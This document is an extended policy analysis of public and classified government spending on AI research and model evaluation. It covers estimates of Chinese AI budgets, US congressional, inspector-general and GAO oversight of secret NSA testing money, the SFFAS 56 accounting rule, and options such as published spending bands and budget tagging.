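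For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold read funding calls for the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 smaller projects. Of these, 22 counted as AI under a strict rule, which looked for AI itself or "intelligent" systems, and 85 under a generous rule that accepted words such as "smart" and "robot". The calls gave no amounts for individual projects, so they divided each programme's money equally among its projects. AI's share of the money was then 3 percent under the strict rule and 13 percent under the generous one. They lowered the upper figure to 10 percent because many of the extra projects probably spent heavily on hardware.

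| Part | Total research spending, yuan | Assumed AI share | AI research, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion | 1–3% | 0.65–2 billion |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 billion | 3–10% | 11–37 billion |
| Presumed military research | 185 billion | 1–10% | 1.8–19 billion |
| All parts | | | 13.5–57.5 billion |

The total is $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold gave it "very low certainty" and asked readers not to cite the parts on their own. The parts are still worth examining because they show where the uncertainty comes from.

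The military estimate starts from the 308.8 billion yuan by which the finance ministry's total exceeded the sum of its published items. Following earlier scholars, Acharya and Arnold presumed that some of this gap was military spending. They then calculated military research spending as if all of it was, though they considered that highly unlikely. An earlier study had found that about 60 percent of the defence agencies' science spending in 2011 went to research, and applying that share to the whole gap gave 185 billion yuan for 2018. They had no evidence on how much of that went to AI, so they assumed 1 to 10 percent, roughly as in civilian research.

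Military AI spending could be below the range's low end of 1.8 billion yuan, because that figure uses the lowest AI share but still counts the whole gap as military money. If only half the gap was military, the low end would fall to about 0.9 billion.

The ministry's totals include local government spending, so the civilian estimate already covers it. But earlier research on the unexplained money covered only the central government, and Acharya and Arnold extended it to local budgets to get a comprehensive upper limit. A note in their study divides the unexplained money into 88 billion yuan of central money and 300 billion of local money, which adds up to 388 billion rather than the 308.8 billion total. If the total and the central figure are right, the local part is about 221 billion.

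Most of the presumed military money is local. Using only the central 88 billion yuan would therefore reduce the top of the military range from 19 billion yuan to about 5 billion, and the top of the overall total from $8.4 billion to about $6.4 billion.

Acharya and Arnold separated research spending from the local and central government money in China's "guidance funds", which are state-backed investment funds that buy stakes in companies. They estimated that these funds might have put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, under generous assumptions. They left this money out of the research total because most of it probably did not pay for research, and because the funds often raise much less than they announce.

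The estimate had weaknesses but was good enough to reject some popular claims. An American general said in 2018 that Chinese spending on AI would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, and commentators often treated this as government research money. China's entire reported public research spending in 2018 was about $63 billion, so $70 billion for public AI research was implausible even if the assumed AI shares were far off.

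Agreement between two methods adds less confidence when they share a source of error. Acharya and Arnold checked their share for basic research against publications: 3.2 percent of Chinese academic articles in 2018 mentioned AI terms, very close to the 3.1 percent for grants. But they used the same keywords for both, so if the list included too many vague terms, both percentages would be too high and would still agree. A manual check of the largest grants did find several that had little to do with AI.

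#### What researchers have published since

CSET later used military contracts, so it did not have to guess what the gap in the accounts contained. According to the South China Morning Post, its researchers examined more than 18,300 published contracts from the Chinese armed forces and concluded that China might be spending as much on military AI as the United States, or more. Public contracts are better evidence of what the military buys than an assumed share of a residual, but they leave out secret purchases and work inside military laboratories. Buying AI equipment is also different from paying for research. For these reasons, the result cannot simply replace the military row in the table.

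None of these studies isolates spending on safety. The closest is ETO's count of papers, in which 12 percent of safety articles had authors at Chinese institutions and 30 percent had authors at American ones. Applying the worldwide safety share of 2 percent to CSET's range would give $40 million to $168 million for 2018. The true share in China may be lower, because Chinese authors are less prominent in safety than in AI research overall, at least in English.

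The paper count is also incomplete. ETO's *Documentation* explains that the count includes only articles with English titles or abstracts, and that ETO cannot know how much military or commercial research never becomes public. If the Chinese military runs a large programme to test models for dangerous behaviour, the programme might appear in neither the papers nor the published contracts.

### Adding open, mixed and classified parts

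A national total has to combine amounts that differ greatly in quality. The simplest way is to write each amount as a range, then add the low ends together and the high ends together. An exact amount has the same figure at both ends.

For the United States, researchers can count CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 as the open part. The mixed part can be the other $46 million in NIST's AI budget, of which anything from none to all might count. The classified part would be between $2 billion and $9 billion, assuming the press report about the NSA was right and "billions" means an amount in that range. The total would cover money connected with testing, not just testing itself.

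| Part | Low | High | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: CAISI | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Mixed: other AI work at NIST | $0 | $46 million | $46 million |
| Classified: the NSA as reported | $2,000 million | $9,000 million | $7,000 million |
| Total | $2,010 million | $9,056 million | $7,046 million |

The classified part accounts for more than 99 percent of the range's width. If NIST published an exact split of its AI budget, the range would shrink by less than 1 percent. Learning only whether the NSA's amount was above or below $5.5 billion would cut the range roughly in half. A researcher with limited time should therefore work on the NSA figure first, unless they are studying NIST itself.

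The precise figures can also make the total look more accurate than it is. The midpoint of the range is $5.533 billion, and its last digits come entirely from NIST's budget. Reporting the total as "between $2 billion and $9 billion" is more honest, with the $10 million listed separately because rounding would hide it.

Even the $2 billion minimum depends on the report being right. If the classified range were $20 million to $900 million, which is closer to what the computing prices suggested, the total would run from $30 million to $956 million, and the classified part would still account for about 95 percent of the width of that range. Publishing the two totals separately, each with its assumptions, is better than merging them into one range from $30 million to $9 billion.

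Adding up the low ends and the high ends gives too wide a range when a total has many parts with unrelated errors. Five programmes that each cost between $10 million and $30 million would total between $50 million and $150 million, but the true total would be near either end only if all five costs were near the same end of their ranges. If the errors are independent, a better half-width is $10 million times the square root of five, or about $22 million, which gives a range of $78 million to $122 million. This method hardly narrows the range in the NSA example, because one part is much more uncertain than the others. It can also make the range too narrow if the same keyword list or attribution rule produced all five estimates, since one mistake would push them in the same direction.

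Published budgets can add more uncertainty to an estimate than secret ones. In CSET's estimate for China, the range for applied research is 26 billion yuan wide, compared with about 17 billion for military research. The wider range comes from civilian programmes for which China publishes total spending but not the share spent on AI. Better sorting of those programmes by AI content would have narrowed the estimate more than learning the exact military figure.

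## Who can check classified spending, and what does an audit prove?

Suppose Congress secretly gives the NSA $100 million to test AI models. The agency spends $60 million on tests and $40 million on chips that its analysts end up using for ordinary intelligence work. Someone checking the spending could ask whether it was lawful, whether the money went to evaluation, and whether the evaluation worked.

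Whether the spending was lawful, how much went to evaluation, and whether the evaluation worked are separate questions. The spending would be lawful if Congress had approved "testing and related computing", but only $60 million would have gone to evaluation. If the tests missed a dangerous ability that criminals discovered a month later, the evaluation would not have worked well. Several American bodies can find out the amount, but their routine checks mostly concern legality and bookkeeping, and few of the people who see the figure are allowed to disclose it.

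### Congress and the classified annex

A request for classified funding starts in a secret budget document. According to the Congressional Research Service, the armed services, appropriations and intelligence committees of each chamber share jurisdiction over the classified lines in the Pentagon's budget. If they approve the request, the amount goes into a classified annex to the public bill or report. Committee members and their cleared staff can read the annex, and other members of Congress can usually ask to see it in a secure room.

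No member of Congress may publish a classified amount on their own authority. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their chamber can still discipline them. The Senate intelligence committee can vote to release classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide. A senator who thinks $100 million is too little can argue for more in a closed meeting, but in public she can say little more than that she is worried.

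The committees can ask all three questions. They can make the NSA's director explain what the money bought and what the tests found, and they can withhold next year's funding if the answers are poor. Their main constraint is time. The $100 million is about 0.13 percent of the $78.1 billion National Intelligence Program. If a committee's staff had 1,000 hours to review the whole program and divided them in proportion to spending, the tests would get 77 minutes. A new and controversial program would probably get more, but the public cannot find out how much.

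### Inspectors general and GAO

Once the NSA starts spending, its inspector general can examine the contracts and staff records. Inspectors general are watchdogs who work inside a department or agency and report to both its head and Congress. An inspector general could establish that analysts were using $40 million of the chips and investigate whether the tests were any good. The public would see only an unclassified version of the findings, if the office released one. No inspector general seems to have published a review of what the NSA spends on testing AI models.

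GAO works for Congress, so it is more independent of the agencies it examines. Agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their activities and financial transactions, according to OpenJurist's *31 USC 716*. If an agency delays, GAO can send a written request, which the agency's head has 20 days to answer. The law exempts certain expenditures. GAO's employees face the same penalties for leaking information as the agency's own staff, according to Counsel Stack's *31 U.S.C. § 716*. The risk of leaks is therefore a fairly weak reason to keep them out.

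Even so, intelligence agencies have often limited what GAO can see. MuckRock, a news site that publishes government records, describes the NSA as unusually cooperative in the early 1990s, when a GAO team worked there full time. But when GAO asked in late 1993 for material on Pentagon programmes in the national intelligence budget, a senior intelligence official refused. The NSA's testing of AI models might well be in that budget today.

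GAO told Congress in 2001 that the CIA sometimes provided the information it requested, sometimes did so with restrictions, and sometimes refused. GAO had the most success getting information when it asked for assessments of foreign threats and the CIA did not see the audit as oversight of its own activities. By that logic, the CIA would help more with a GAO study of foreign hackers' use of AI than with one on whether the CIA had wasted money testing models.

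The executive branch argued that only the congressional intelligence committees had the authority to oversee intelligence. McClanahan (2024), a critic of the agencies' secrecy, told a House hearing that Gene Dodaro, the head of GAO, had thoroughly refuted this reading of the law. Dodaro also warned that the agencies' resistance had greatly impeded GAO's work for the intelligence committees themselves. This suggests that the argument protected the agencies more than the committees' authority.

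Congress compromised in 2010 by telling the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on GAO's access. A congressional official called a draft "shockingly bad", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The final version, ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), was more accommodating. Under it, agencies are to "generally" cooperate with audits and make information available to cleared GAO staff, according to the Federation's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and the Director oversees the agencies that would want them.

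In 2016 Congress took a firmer approach to the National Reconnaissance Office. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, entitles GAO to the cost, schedule and performance information it needs to assess the office's programmes when the defence or intelligence committees require an assessment. Spy satellites are among the government's most secret purchases, so it is hard to argue that GAO could not be trusted with the cost of testing AI models.

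### What a failed audit means

At the end of the year, accountants add up the spending and auditors examine the result. Federal law makes the Pentagon's inspector general responsible for this audit, which takes more than 1,500 auditors, according to DoW OIG's *DoW Financial Statement Audit*. Starting in fiscal 2027, the office will hire an accounting firm to do the department-wide audit and will supervise the work.

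Auditors can give four kinds of opinion. A clean opinion means the financial statements are fair in all important respects, and a qualified opinion means they are fair apart from specified problems. An adverse opinion means the statements are seriously wrong. A disclaimer means the auditors could not get enough reliable evidence to reach an opinion.

The Pentagon received its ninth consecutive audit disclaimer for fiscal 2026, in a result released on November 16. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*, a Reuters report, calls this a failed audit. A disclaimer does not establish theft, as IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers After Pentagon Fails Another* points out, but it also does not show that the money went where the Pentagon's accounts record it.

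In the fiscal 2025 audit, the Pentagon could not give auditors a complete list of the transactions behind its totals, and it had reported $18.9 billion as spent that it had not spent. That error is more than nine times the $2 billion that the NSA would have to spend on testing to justify the word "billions". The inspector general lists 26 serious weaknesses, all of which had appeared in earlier audits.

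Some parts of the department pass their own audits. Its chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, told Reuters that 14 of its 25 separately audited units had clean opinions, up from 11, and that these units held 56 percent of its assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, relaying a Breaking Defense report, gives 12 clean opinions so far, with four more expected by February 2027, which would bring the share of assets to 56 percent. Reuters' higher count may include some opinions not yet issued.

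Two of the four expected opinions are for intelligence agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In 2011, neither agency was ready to submit its accounts to an independent audit, nor was the NSA, according to a Senate committee report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2011). The CIA had submitted its accounts and received a disclaimer. So secret agencies can produce accounts that auditors will approve, but it has taken them a long time.

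A clean audit opinion for the NSA would still reveal little about its spending on AI tests. Auditors look for errors big enough to affect a reader's judgement, and they set the threshold in proportion to the size of the accounts. If the NSA's budget is about $16 billion, as the rough estimate from the 2013 leak suggested, a threshold of 1 percent would be $160 million. The agency could record the $100 million for AI tests under the wrong heading without necessarily losing its clean opinion. Even accurate accounts might list the chips only as "equipment", without recording who used them.

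Better accounts would make spending on AI testing easier to measure, but only if the Pentagon's managers recorded it separately. The department's comptroller sets financial policy, but GAO reported on November 30 that it had found no document giving the comptroller power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow that policy. A board that oversees the department's finances has been inactive since September 2025. If the comptroller asked every programme to give AI testing its own accounting code, the services might not do it.

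Congress has given the Pentagon until December 31, 2028 to get a clean audit opinion. To prepare, the department plans to reduce its 25 opinions to eight. This may well make the audit easier to pass, but an opinion on a larger unit gives outsiders less information about each agency in it.

### Published accounts that agencies may alter

Since 2018, *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (SFFAS 56) has allowed American federal agencies to alter their published financial statements to protect secrets. The standard comes from the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which decides how federal agencies must present their accounts.

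SFFAS 56 allows three kinds of change. An agency may move an amount from one line of its statement to another without explaining the move, or leave out information that other standards require, as long as its overall results stay the same. It may also leave a whole organisation out of its accounts, and another agency may include that organisation instead, which can change both agencies' totals. Finally, the board may issue "interpretations" that allow other changes, including to the totals, and these interpretations may be secret.

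An invented agency could use the first of these powers to hide its AI testing:

| Line in the accounts | True cost | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI model testing | $100 million | Not shown |
| Network defence | $500 million | $500 million |
| Administration | $400 million | $500 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

The published total is correct, but a reader would conclude that the agency did no AI testing and spent heavily on administration. Properly cleared auditors would not be misled, because under SFFAS 56 the agency is expected to tell them how it applied the rule, and it keeps the accurate accounts for them to examine in secret. The altered statement would still count as complying with accounting standards, so it could receive a clean opinion.

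Readers cannot find out whether an agency has changed its accounts to protect classified information. Every agency, whether it altered nothing or moved billions, must print the same sentence explaining that the standards allow such changes, and no agency may disclose whether it made any.

The board adopted the rule after the Pentagon, which was preparing for its first full audit, warned in 2016 that normal accounting would expose secrets. The board argued that without the rule, agencies might have to classify their entire statements and much of the government-wide accounts. It required identical wording because a notice that appeared only in altered accounts would reveal which accounts had been altered. If a civilian department first printed the notice in 2027, for example, foreign spies would know to look there for a new secret programme.

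The CIA supported the change, but the Pentagon's inspector general strongly opposed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Financial Accounts May Be "Modified" to Shield Classified Programs*. The inspector general doubted that publishing summary amounts would necessarily reveal secrets, and asked whether agencies could now record false amounts to mislead readers. Kearney & Company, an accounting firm, wanted agencies to keep normal accounts and either classify them or black out the sensitive parts, which would at least let readers know what was missing.

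The board's argument is convincing for a civilian department with a hidden programme, where even a visible redaction would be a clue. It is much weaker for the NSA. Everyone knows that the NSA has secrets, so an adversary would learn almost nothing from a notice that it had altered its accounts. The board applied one rule to every agency, so readers lost information even where the secrecy protected very little.

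The board also dropped a safeguard from an early draft that would have required agencies to keep records reconciling altered amounts with the true ones. Its reason was that other accounting standards did not go into such detail, though it still expects agencies to keep adequate records. FASAB's *Classified Activities* explains that only people with the right clearance and a need to know may read its classified interpretation of the rule. Outsiders therefore cannot read all the conditions under which agencies may alter their accounts.

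SFFAS 56 applies to financial statements, which report past spending, not to budget requests or appropriations. It therefore gives no reason to doubt CAISI's $10 million, which comes from a congressional statement. But under the standard, the absence of AI testing from an agency's published accounts is not evidence that the agency did none.

### The Pentagon's secret plan for $150 billion

In October 2025 the Pentagon kept much of its plan for spending about $150 billion secret, and lawmakers objected. Congress had approved the money that July through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The House version of the bill would have required a detailed spending plan within 45 days. Republicans removed that requirement after the Senate parliamentarian decided it was not budgetary, which left it open to challenge under the reconciliation rules.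 The chairs of the two armed services committees then asked informally for a plan by August 22.

The Pentagon missed that date. On October 21, Bertuca (2025) reported that the Pentagon had sent Congress a plan for about $90 billion of the money, with classified details (*DOD sends Congress first ‘tranche’ of budget reconciliation spending plan*). Three days later, Bertuca (2025) reported that it was unclear why the Pentagon had marked the entire document as secret (*DOD's decision to classify budget reconciliation spending plan draws concerns*).

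The Pentagon does not seem to have given a public reason. In a February 3 letter published by the Senate Budget Committee (2026), ten senators led by Oregon Democrat Jeff Merkley pointed out that the money covered barracks repairs and personnel benefits, which are not sensitive. They argued that the Pentagon had not fully classified such plans even at the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It had normally put the sensitive parts in a secret appendix.

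The Pentagon released an unclassified plan later in February 2026. Merkley credited the senators' letter in a statement from the Senate Budget Committee, though the timing alone does not prove that the letter prompted the release. The plan covers about $152 billion, all of which the Pentagon intended to spend in fiscal 2026, even though the money was available until September 2029. Breaking Defense's *Reconciliation revealed* (2026) found that the plan listed exact numbers of missiles but kept investments in new combat aircraft secret.

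Federal News Network's *DoD plans to spend entire $152 billion from reconciliation bill in one* (2026) identifies two items for AI, each worth $250 million, or 25 times CAISI's annual appropriation. One is for the Pentagon's "artificial intelligence ecosystem", which the plan says will pay for existing pilot projects, a chatbot platform for the whole department and new trials of AI agents. The other is for AI at Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and its details remain classified.

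Neither item has a published amount for testing. The public description of the first helps researchers judge what kind of work the money supports, but for the second, even the kind of work is secret. Researchers therefore learned more from the release about what the Pentagon was buying than about how much it spent on making AI safe.

The same dispute could recur over a larger sum. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon wants another $350 billion through reconciliation, including the $46.0 billion for AI computing infrastructure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns* reports unease about this approach across the political spectrum. A clause requiring a public spending plan could face the same Senate objection as the last one, so lawmakers who want a plan would do better to require it in the annual defence policy act.

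### How Britain checks its intelligence agencies

Britain also keeps the details of its intelligence spending secret, but it is more open about where it has removed information. The National Audit Office audits the Single Intelligence Account, which funds GCHQ, MI5 and MI6, and its auditors can see the detailed accounts behind the published total. They check whether the accounts are fair and whether the agencies spent the money on purposes that Parliament approved. Because the approved purpose is as broad as intelligence and security, spending on almost any AI test would count as approved.

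The nine members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, drawn from both houses, question the agencies in private about their spending and work. The committee sends each report to the prime minister before publication, and the prime minister can require it to remove material that would harm the agencies' work. The published version has asterisks where words and figures were removed.

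A reader who sees asterisks beside the cost of a GCHQ project knows that the government has withheld a figure. This reveals more than the American approach but doesn't mislead the reader, whereas under SFFAS 56 an American reader could see a plausible figure with no sign that it was wrong.

Neither British body seems to have published a cost for the agencies' testing of AI models or an assessment of how well it works. When GCHQ's experts help AISI with a test, the National Audit Office could in principle examine both organisations' spending, because it also audits AISI's parent ministry. The intelligence committee would mainly see GCHQ's spending, and the Commons science committee would mainly see AISI's. The auditors are therefore best placed to add up the full cost of a joint test, but nobody appears to have asked them to do so.

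### Lawful, relevant and effective

The checks differ most in what they can establish about a classified testing programme:

| Check | Was the money spent lawfully? | Was it spent on evaluation? | Did the evaluation work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Yes, if they ask | Yes, if they ask | In part, mostly from what the agency tells them |
| Inspector general | Yes | Yes, in a special review | Yes, with technical help |
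| GAO | Yes, if it gets access | Yes, if it gets access | Yes, with access and technical help |
| Yearly financial audit | In part | Rarely | No |
| UK National Audit Office | Yes | Only in a special study | Only in a special study |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | In part | Yes, if it asks | In part, mostly from what the agencies tell it |

Checking whether the money went to evaluation depends mostly on what records the agency kept. If the NSA kept no logs of who used its computers and why, even an investigator with every clearance would have to estimate the share.

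Financial accounts cannot show whether the evaluation worked, because that is a technical question. Suppose the NSA tests 20 models and reports that three could break into a well-defended network. Over the following year, outside researchers and real attacks show that five of the 20 could do it, including those three. The tests missed two of the five dangerous models. To discover this, a reviewer would need the test results, later evidence about the same models, and enough expertise to compare them.

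Financial audits are not designed to assess whether AI testing works, so a government cannot prove that its testing works by citing a clean audit. An agency could pass every financial check while running a useless testing programme, or run an excellent one with accounts so poor that auditors could give no opinion.

### Reforms that Congress has considered since the 1970s

Proposals to improve these checks go back half a century. In 1975 the Senate set up the Church Committee to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee recommended that Congress authorize a national intelligence budget every year, publish the total and consider publishing more detail. It also wanted GAO to fully audit the agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

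Congress now considers an intelligence authorization bill each year. Under a law passed in 2007, more than three decades after the committee began its work, the government also publishes the total appropriated, as ExecutiveGov notes. The proposal for full GAO audits has made less progress. GAO still depends on a directive that allows exceptions and on special laws such as the one for spy satellites. Full audits were the proposal most likely to help with AI testing, because GAO can examine both what a programme costs and whether it works.

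The Aspin-Brown Commission, which reported in 1996, concentrated on how the intelligence budget was organised. It noted that the Pentagon controlled most national intelligence capabilities and that the CIA's money was in the defence budget for secrecy. It recommended a new structure, but CIA money still passes through the Pentagon's accounts. In 2018 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to move money meant for other agencies out of the Air Force's budget. The first Trump administration wanted more study of the security risks, and Congress left the measure out of the final law.

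The 9/11 Commission wanted each intelligence agency's total published as well. Two bills, in 2018 and 2019, would have made individual agencies' funding more open, but neither became law. An official NSA total would replace the estimate based on the 2013 leak, but it would not show what the agency spends on testing.

A narrower reform would give GAO the same right to information about the NSA's testing of AI models that it has had for spy satellites since 2016. GAO could then tell the intelligence committees what the tests cost and whether they work, without publishing secret figures. A clause on GAO's access would fit in the fiscal 2027 authorization bill that the House intelligence committee has approved, which combines more investment in AI with financial accountability measures.

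## What could governments publish without exposing secrets?

The United States kept even the total of its intelligence spending secret until October 1997. Officials had warned for decades that publishing the total would help foreign spies, but the government now releases it every year. The experience since 1997 is the best available evidence of how much a government could safely publish about testing AI models.

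### How the intelligence total became public

The secrecy is about as old as the CIA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*, a 1949 law let other agencies transfer money to the CIA, so its funding stayed unmarked inside the defence budget. In the mid-1970s the Senate's Church Committee and the House's Pike Committee called on the government to publish the total. President Ford and the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, asked the Senate not to. The Senate intelligence committee recommended publication by one vote in 1977, but the full Senate never acted. The House intelligence committee then unanimously rejected the idea, even though the next CIA director, Stansfield Turner, was willing to accept one overall figure.

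In April 1996 President Clinton decided that publishing the total intelligence budget each year would do no harm. The CIA still refused to release it, and Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists sued. In October 1997 the agency disclosed in a one-sentence court filing that the total for that fiscal year was $26.6 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1997) quoted the new director, George Tenet, as promising to draw "a firm line at the top line".

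Tenet also released the next year's total, $26.7 billion, but withheld the fiscal 1999 figure. In *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, a sworn statement for a second lawsuit by Aftergood, he argued that a change in the total would show foreign governments how Washington rated its own intelligence programmes. An increase would mean it thought they were inadequate. Publishing both the request and the appropriation would be worse, he said, because the difference would show exactly how much Congress had added or cut, and press reports often named the programmes involved. He also argued that foreign spies would no longer have to spend time working out the total and could turn to other American secrets.

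A federal judge accepted these arguments in November 1999, according to *CIA does not have to reveal budget request information* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1999). The Federation's newsletter, Secrecy & Government Bulletin, called the claim of harm "improbable" in *The Lessons of Intelligence Budget Secrecy* (2000).

Congress settled the dispute in 2007 by acting on the 9/11 Commission's advice. The Director of National Intelligence must now publish the total appropriated for the national program within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. The government began publishing the budget request for the national program in 2011 and for the military program in 2012.

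The government now routinely publishes the figures that Tenet wanted to protect. He released the 1998 total partly because it was less than 0.4 percent above the previous one and so revealed no trend. In ODNI's published series, the combined total has changed by more than 0.4 percent in nearly every year since 2007, and by more than 10 percent in four of those years.

No official seems to have publicly identified any harm from these releases. The 2007 law lets the president withhold a year's total by telling Congress that publishing it would damage national security, but no year is missing from the series. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* states that releasing the $50.0 billion total "does not jeopardize any classified activities", although the request was 49 percent larger than the previous one.

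This evidence is not conclusive. A foreign intelligence service that learned something useful would not announce it, the American government might keep any damage secret, and the Pentagon is vouching for its own decision. But officials who wanted to end the releases would have had good reason to cite an example of harm, and almost two decades to do so.

Opponents also predicted that publishing a total would create pressure to publish its details, but ODNI still refuses to release classified amounts below the total. Some smaller amounts were public even before the total was. For fiscal 2005, Congress openly authorized $310.4 million for the central management of the intelligence agencies and $239.4 million for a CIA retirement fund. A government can therefore publish one line of an intelligence budget without publishing the rest, and could do the same for spending on AI testing.

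### Finding a hidden amount by subtraction

Tenet's best argument was that a skilled analyst could use the official total to locate hidden money, by adding up the published budget lines that seemed to contain intelligence funds and checking the sum against that total. Outsiders can already do part of this. The Congressional Research Service added up the Pentagon lines labelled "classified programs" in the fiscal 2025 request and got $89.9 billion, or 10.6 percent of the department's regular request.

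Subtraction can be far more precise. Suppose an agency publishes a total of $10 billion, along with the amount for every activity except one. If the published amounts add up to $8.1 billion, the hidden activity costs $1.9 billion. A yearly series also shows when it started:

| Year | Published total | Sum of the published lines | Hidden line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion | $0 |
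| 2 | $8.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 3 | $10.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $1.9 billion |

A foreign intelligence service would conclude that the programme began in the second year and almost quadrupled in the third. It might guess the programme's purpose from an executive order or a burst of hiring at the same time, then try to recruit someone who worked on it.

How much an adversary can learn by subtraction depends on what else the government publishes. The NSA's total and its other lines are secret, so a figure for its AI testing could only be subtracted from the national program as a whole. Taking $100 million from $78.1 billion leaves $78.0 billion for everything else, and an adversary learns nothing useful from that. The risk is greater for an agency like DARPA, which publishes amounts for most of its programmes and could expose a secret one by publishing an exact total.

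The House intelligence committee argued in 1983 that adversaries can sometimes defeat an intelligence system just by learning that it exists. This is a good reason to hide a new kind of satellite, but a much weaker one for hiding the cost of the NSA's tests of commercial models, because a public executive order has already announced the tests.

### Bands, delays and merged lines

A government can prevent people from working out a hidden budget line by subtraction if it publishes ranges instead of exact amounts, but the total has to be a range too. In the example, publishing only the hidden line as "$1 billion to $5 billion" would achieve nothing, since anyone could still calculate $1.9 billion from the exact total. If the agency gave the total as $7 billion to $12 billion in all three years, the hidden line in the third year could be anything from zero to $3.9 billion. This would keep an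 adversary from telling whether the programme existed, but it would also keep taxpayers from seeing that the agency's budget had grown by a quarter.

The NSA doesn't need to blur its total because the total is already secret. It could publish a band only for AI testing, chosen from a fixed list such as $10 million to $100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, and $1 billion to $10 billion. These bands are very wide, but they would show whether the agency spends billions on testing or much less, which is the main question from the Washington Sun's report.

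Bands can reveal too much when spending crosses from one to the next. If spending rose from $980 million to $1.02 billion, the published band would change, and an adversary who expected slow growth would conclude that the true figure was close to $1 billion. Publishing one band for three years of combined spending would make these changes less frequent but would also hide a sudden increase or cut for longer.

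Delaying publication protects a programme while it is new. With a five-year delay, an agency would publish its exact spending for fiscal 2026 in 2031. Readers could still use subtraction then, but they would learn what the agency was doing five years earlier. The delay gives less protection if the programme still uses the same staff and methods.

AI changes so fast that spending figures published five years late would give the public little help in deciding what to spend today. Five years before fiscal 2026, for example, neither CAISI nor the NSA's AI Security Center existed. Figures published one or two years late would be more useful. The government already publishes the yearly intelligence total after a short delay, releasing the amount appropriated only once the fiscal year has ended.

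Merging budget lines hides a programme inside a larger published amount. Suppose the agency combines the $1.9 billion programme with $2.1 billion of network defence and publishes $4.0 billion for "AI and network security". An adversary who subtracts the other lines gets only the published $4.0 billion. If the merged line grows by $500 million the next year, the increase could have come from either part.

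But merging creates the kind of mixed programme that makes AI safety spending hard to measure. The public would know only that the agency spent between nothing and $4.0 billion on testing. The protection could also fail by accident if another document gave the $2.1 billion for network defence, because a reader could subtract it from the total to find the rest.

For the NSA's tests, publishing a wide spending range soon after the year ends seems the best of these choices. It would reveal little and still be recent enough to inform the next budget. A merged budget line would probably be the worst, because it would add almost nothing to what outsiders can already estimate.

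### Marking each budget line by purpose

An agency can publish an accurate spending band only if it knows roughly what it spends. It can find out through budget tagging, in which officials mark each project or budget line with its purpose and the finance office adds up everything with the same mark. The best-known example is the Rio markers, which the OECD created to track whether foreign aid serves environmental goals such as limiting and adapting to climate change.

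The OECD's climate markers give each project one of three scores. A project scores 2, or "principal", if the climate goal is fundamental to its design or the reason for doing it. It scores 1, or "significant", if its documents state the goal but the main reason for the project is something else. It scores 0 if it does not target the goal. Of the 23 countries that responded to an OECD survey in 2022, 18 based their climate finance reports to the United Nations on the markers, according to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*.

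The markers describe a project's aims but don't measure how much of its money serves them. Suppose a donor spends $100 million on a road, including $10 million to raise one stretch above flood level. If the documents mention adapting to climate change, the road scores 1. Some donors would then report the full $100 million, while the European Union counts 40 percent of any project that scores 1, or $40 million here. Both methods would overstate the $10 million spent on adaptation.

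Donors also score their own projects, and they have promised large amounts of climate finance, which gives them a motive to overstate their climate spending. Development Initiatives explains that an explicit mention of the goal is enough for a score of 1, so an official can raise the total by adding a sentence to a project document. That makes overstating easy, but it doesn't show how often donors do it.

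To make scoring more consistent, the OECD (2011) issued a handbook with worked examples, and a later OECD proposal added a table of typical scores for each sector to "reduce the room for interpretation". OECD (2025) guidance includes both eligibility criteria and such a table. More detailed rules should reduce honest mistakes, but they do less to counter a donor's wish to report a large number.

An AI safety tag could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agency has five $20 million projects. One is entirely about finding dangerous behaviour in models and scores 2. The other four score 1, and each spends a tenth of its money on safety.

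| Way of counting | AI safety spending |
|---|---|
| Every project that scores 1 or 2, in full | $100 million |
| Score 2 in full and 40 percent of score 1 | $52 million |
| What the projects actually spend on safety | $28 million |

Officials should record an amount for each project as well as a score, and briefly explain how they reached the amount. The rules should give examples of what does not count, such as a test that only compares the prices and speeds of two chatbots. Someone with no stake in the total should check a random sample after the money has been spent, because plans change. If a project also has a cybersecurity tag, officials should split its money between the two tags so that the agency doesn't report the same dollars twice.

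Officials with security clearances could use classified systems to tag secret projects and keep the individual tags secret. A commission on reforming the Pentagon's budget process has recommended secure shared systems, which it calls "classified enclaves", for budget documents at every level of secrecy. These would make it easier to add up the tagged spending from several agencies. The government could then publish the total as a range.

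### Asking a cleared auditor to confirm a range

If an agency publishes its own spending band, readers have to trust the agency to report it honestly. An auditor with a security clearance could instead examine the tagged records and publish a short statement that keeps the exact amount secret, for example that the NSA spent between $100 million and $1 billion on evaluating AI models in fiscal 2026.

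The auditor would also have to publish the attribution rule behind the range. If the NSA had a $2 billion cluster that ran tests for a third of the year, an auditor could confirm $1 billion to $10 billion for computers connected with testing and $100 million to $1 billion for the tests themselves. Without seeing an exact figure, the public would learn that the reported "billions" were real but mostly paid for machines with other uses.

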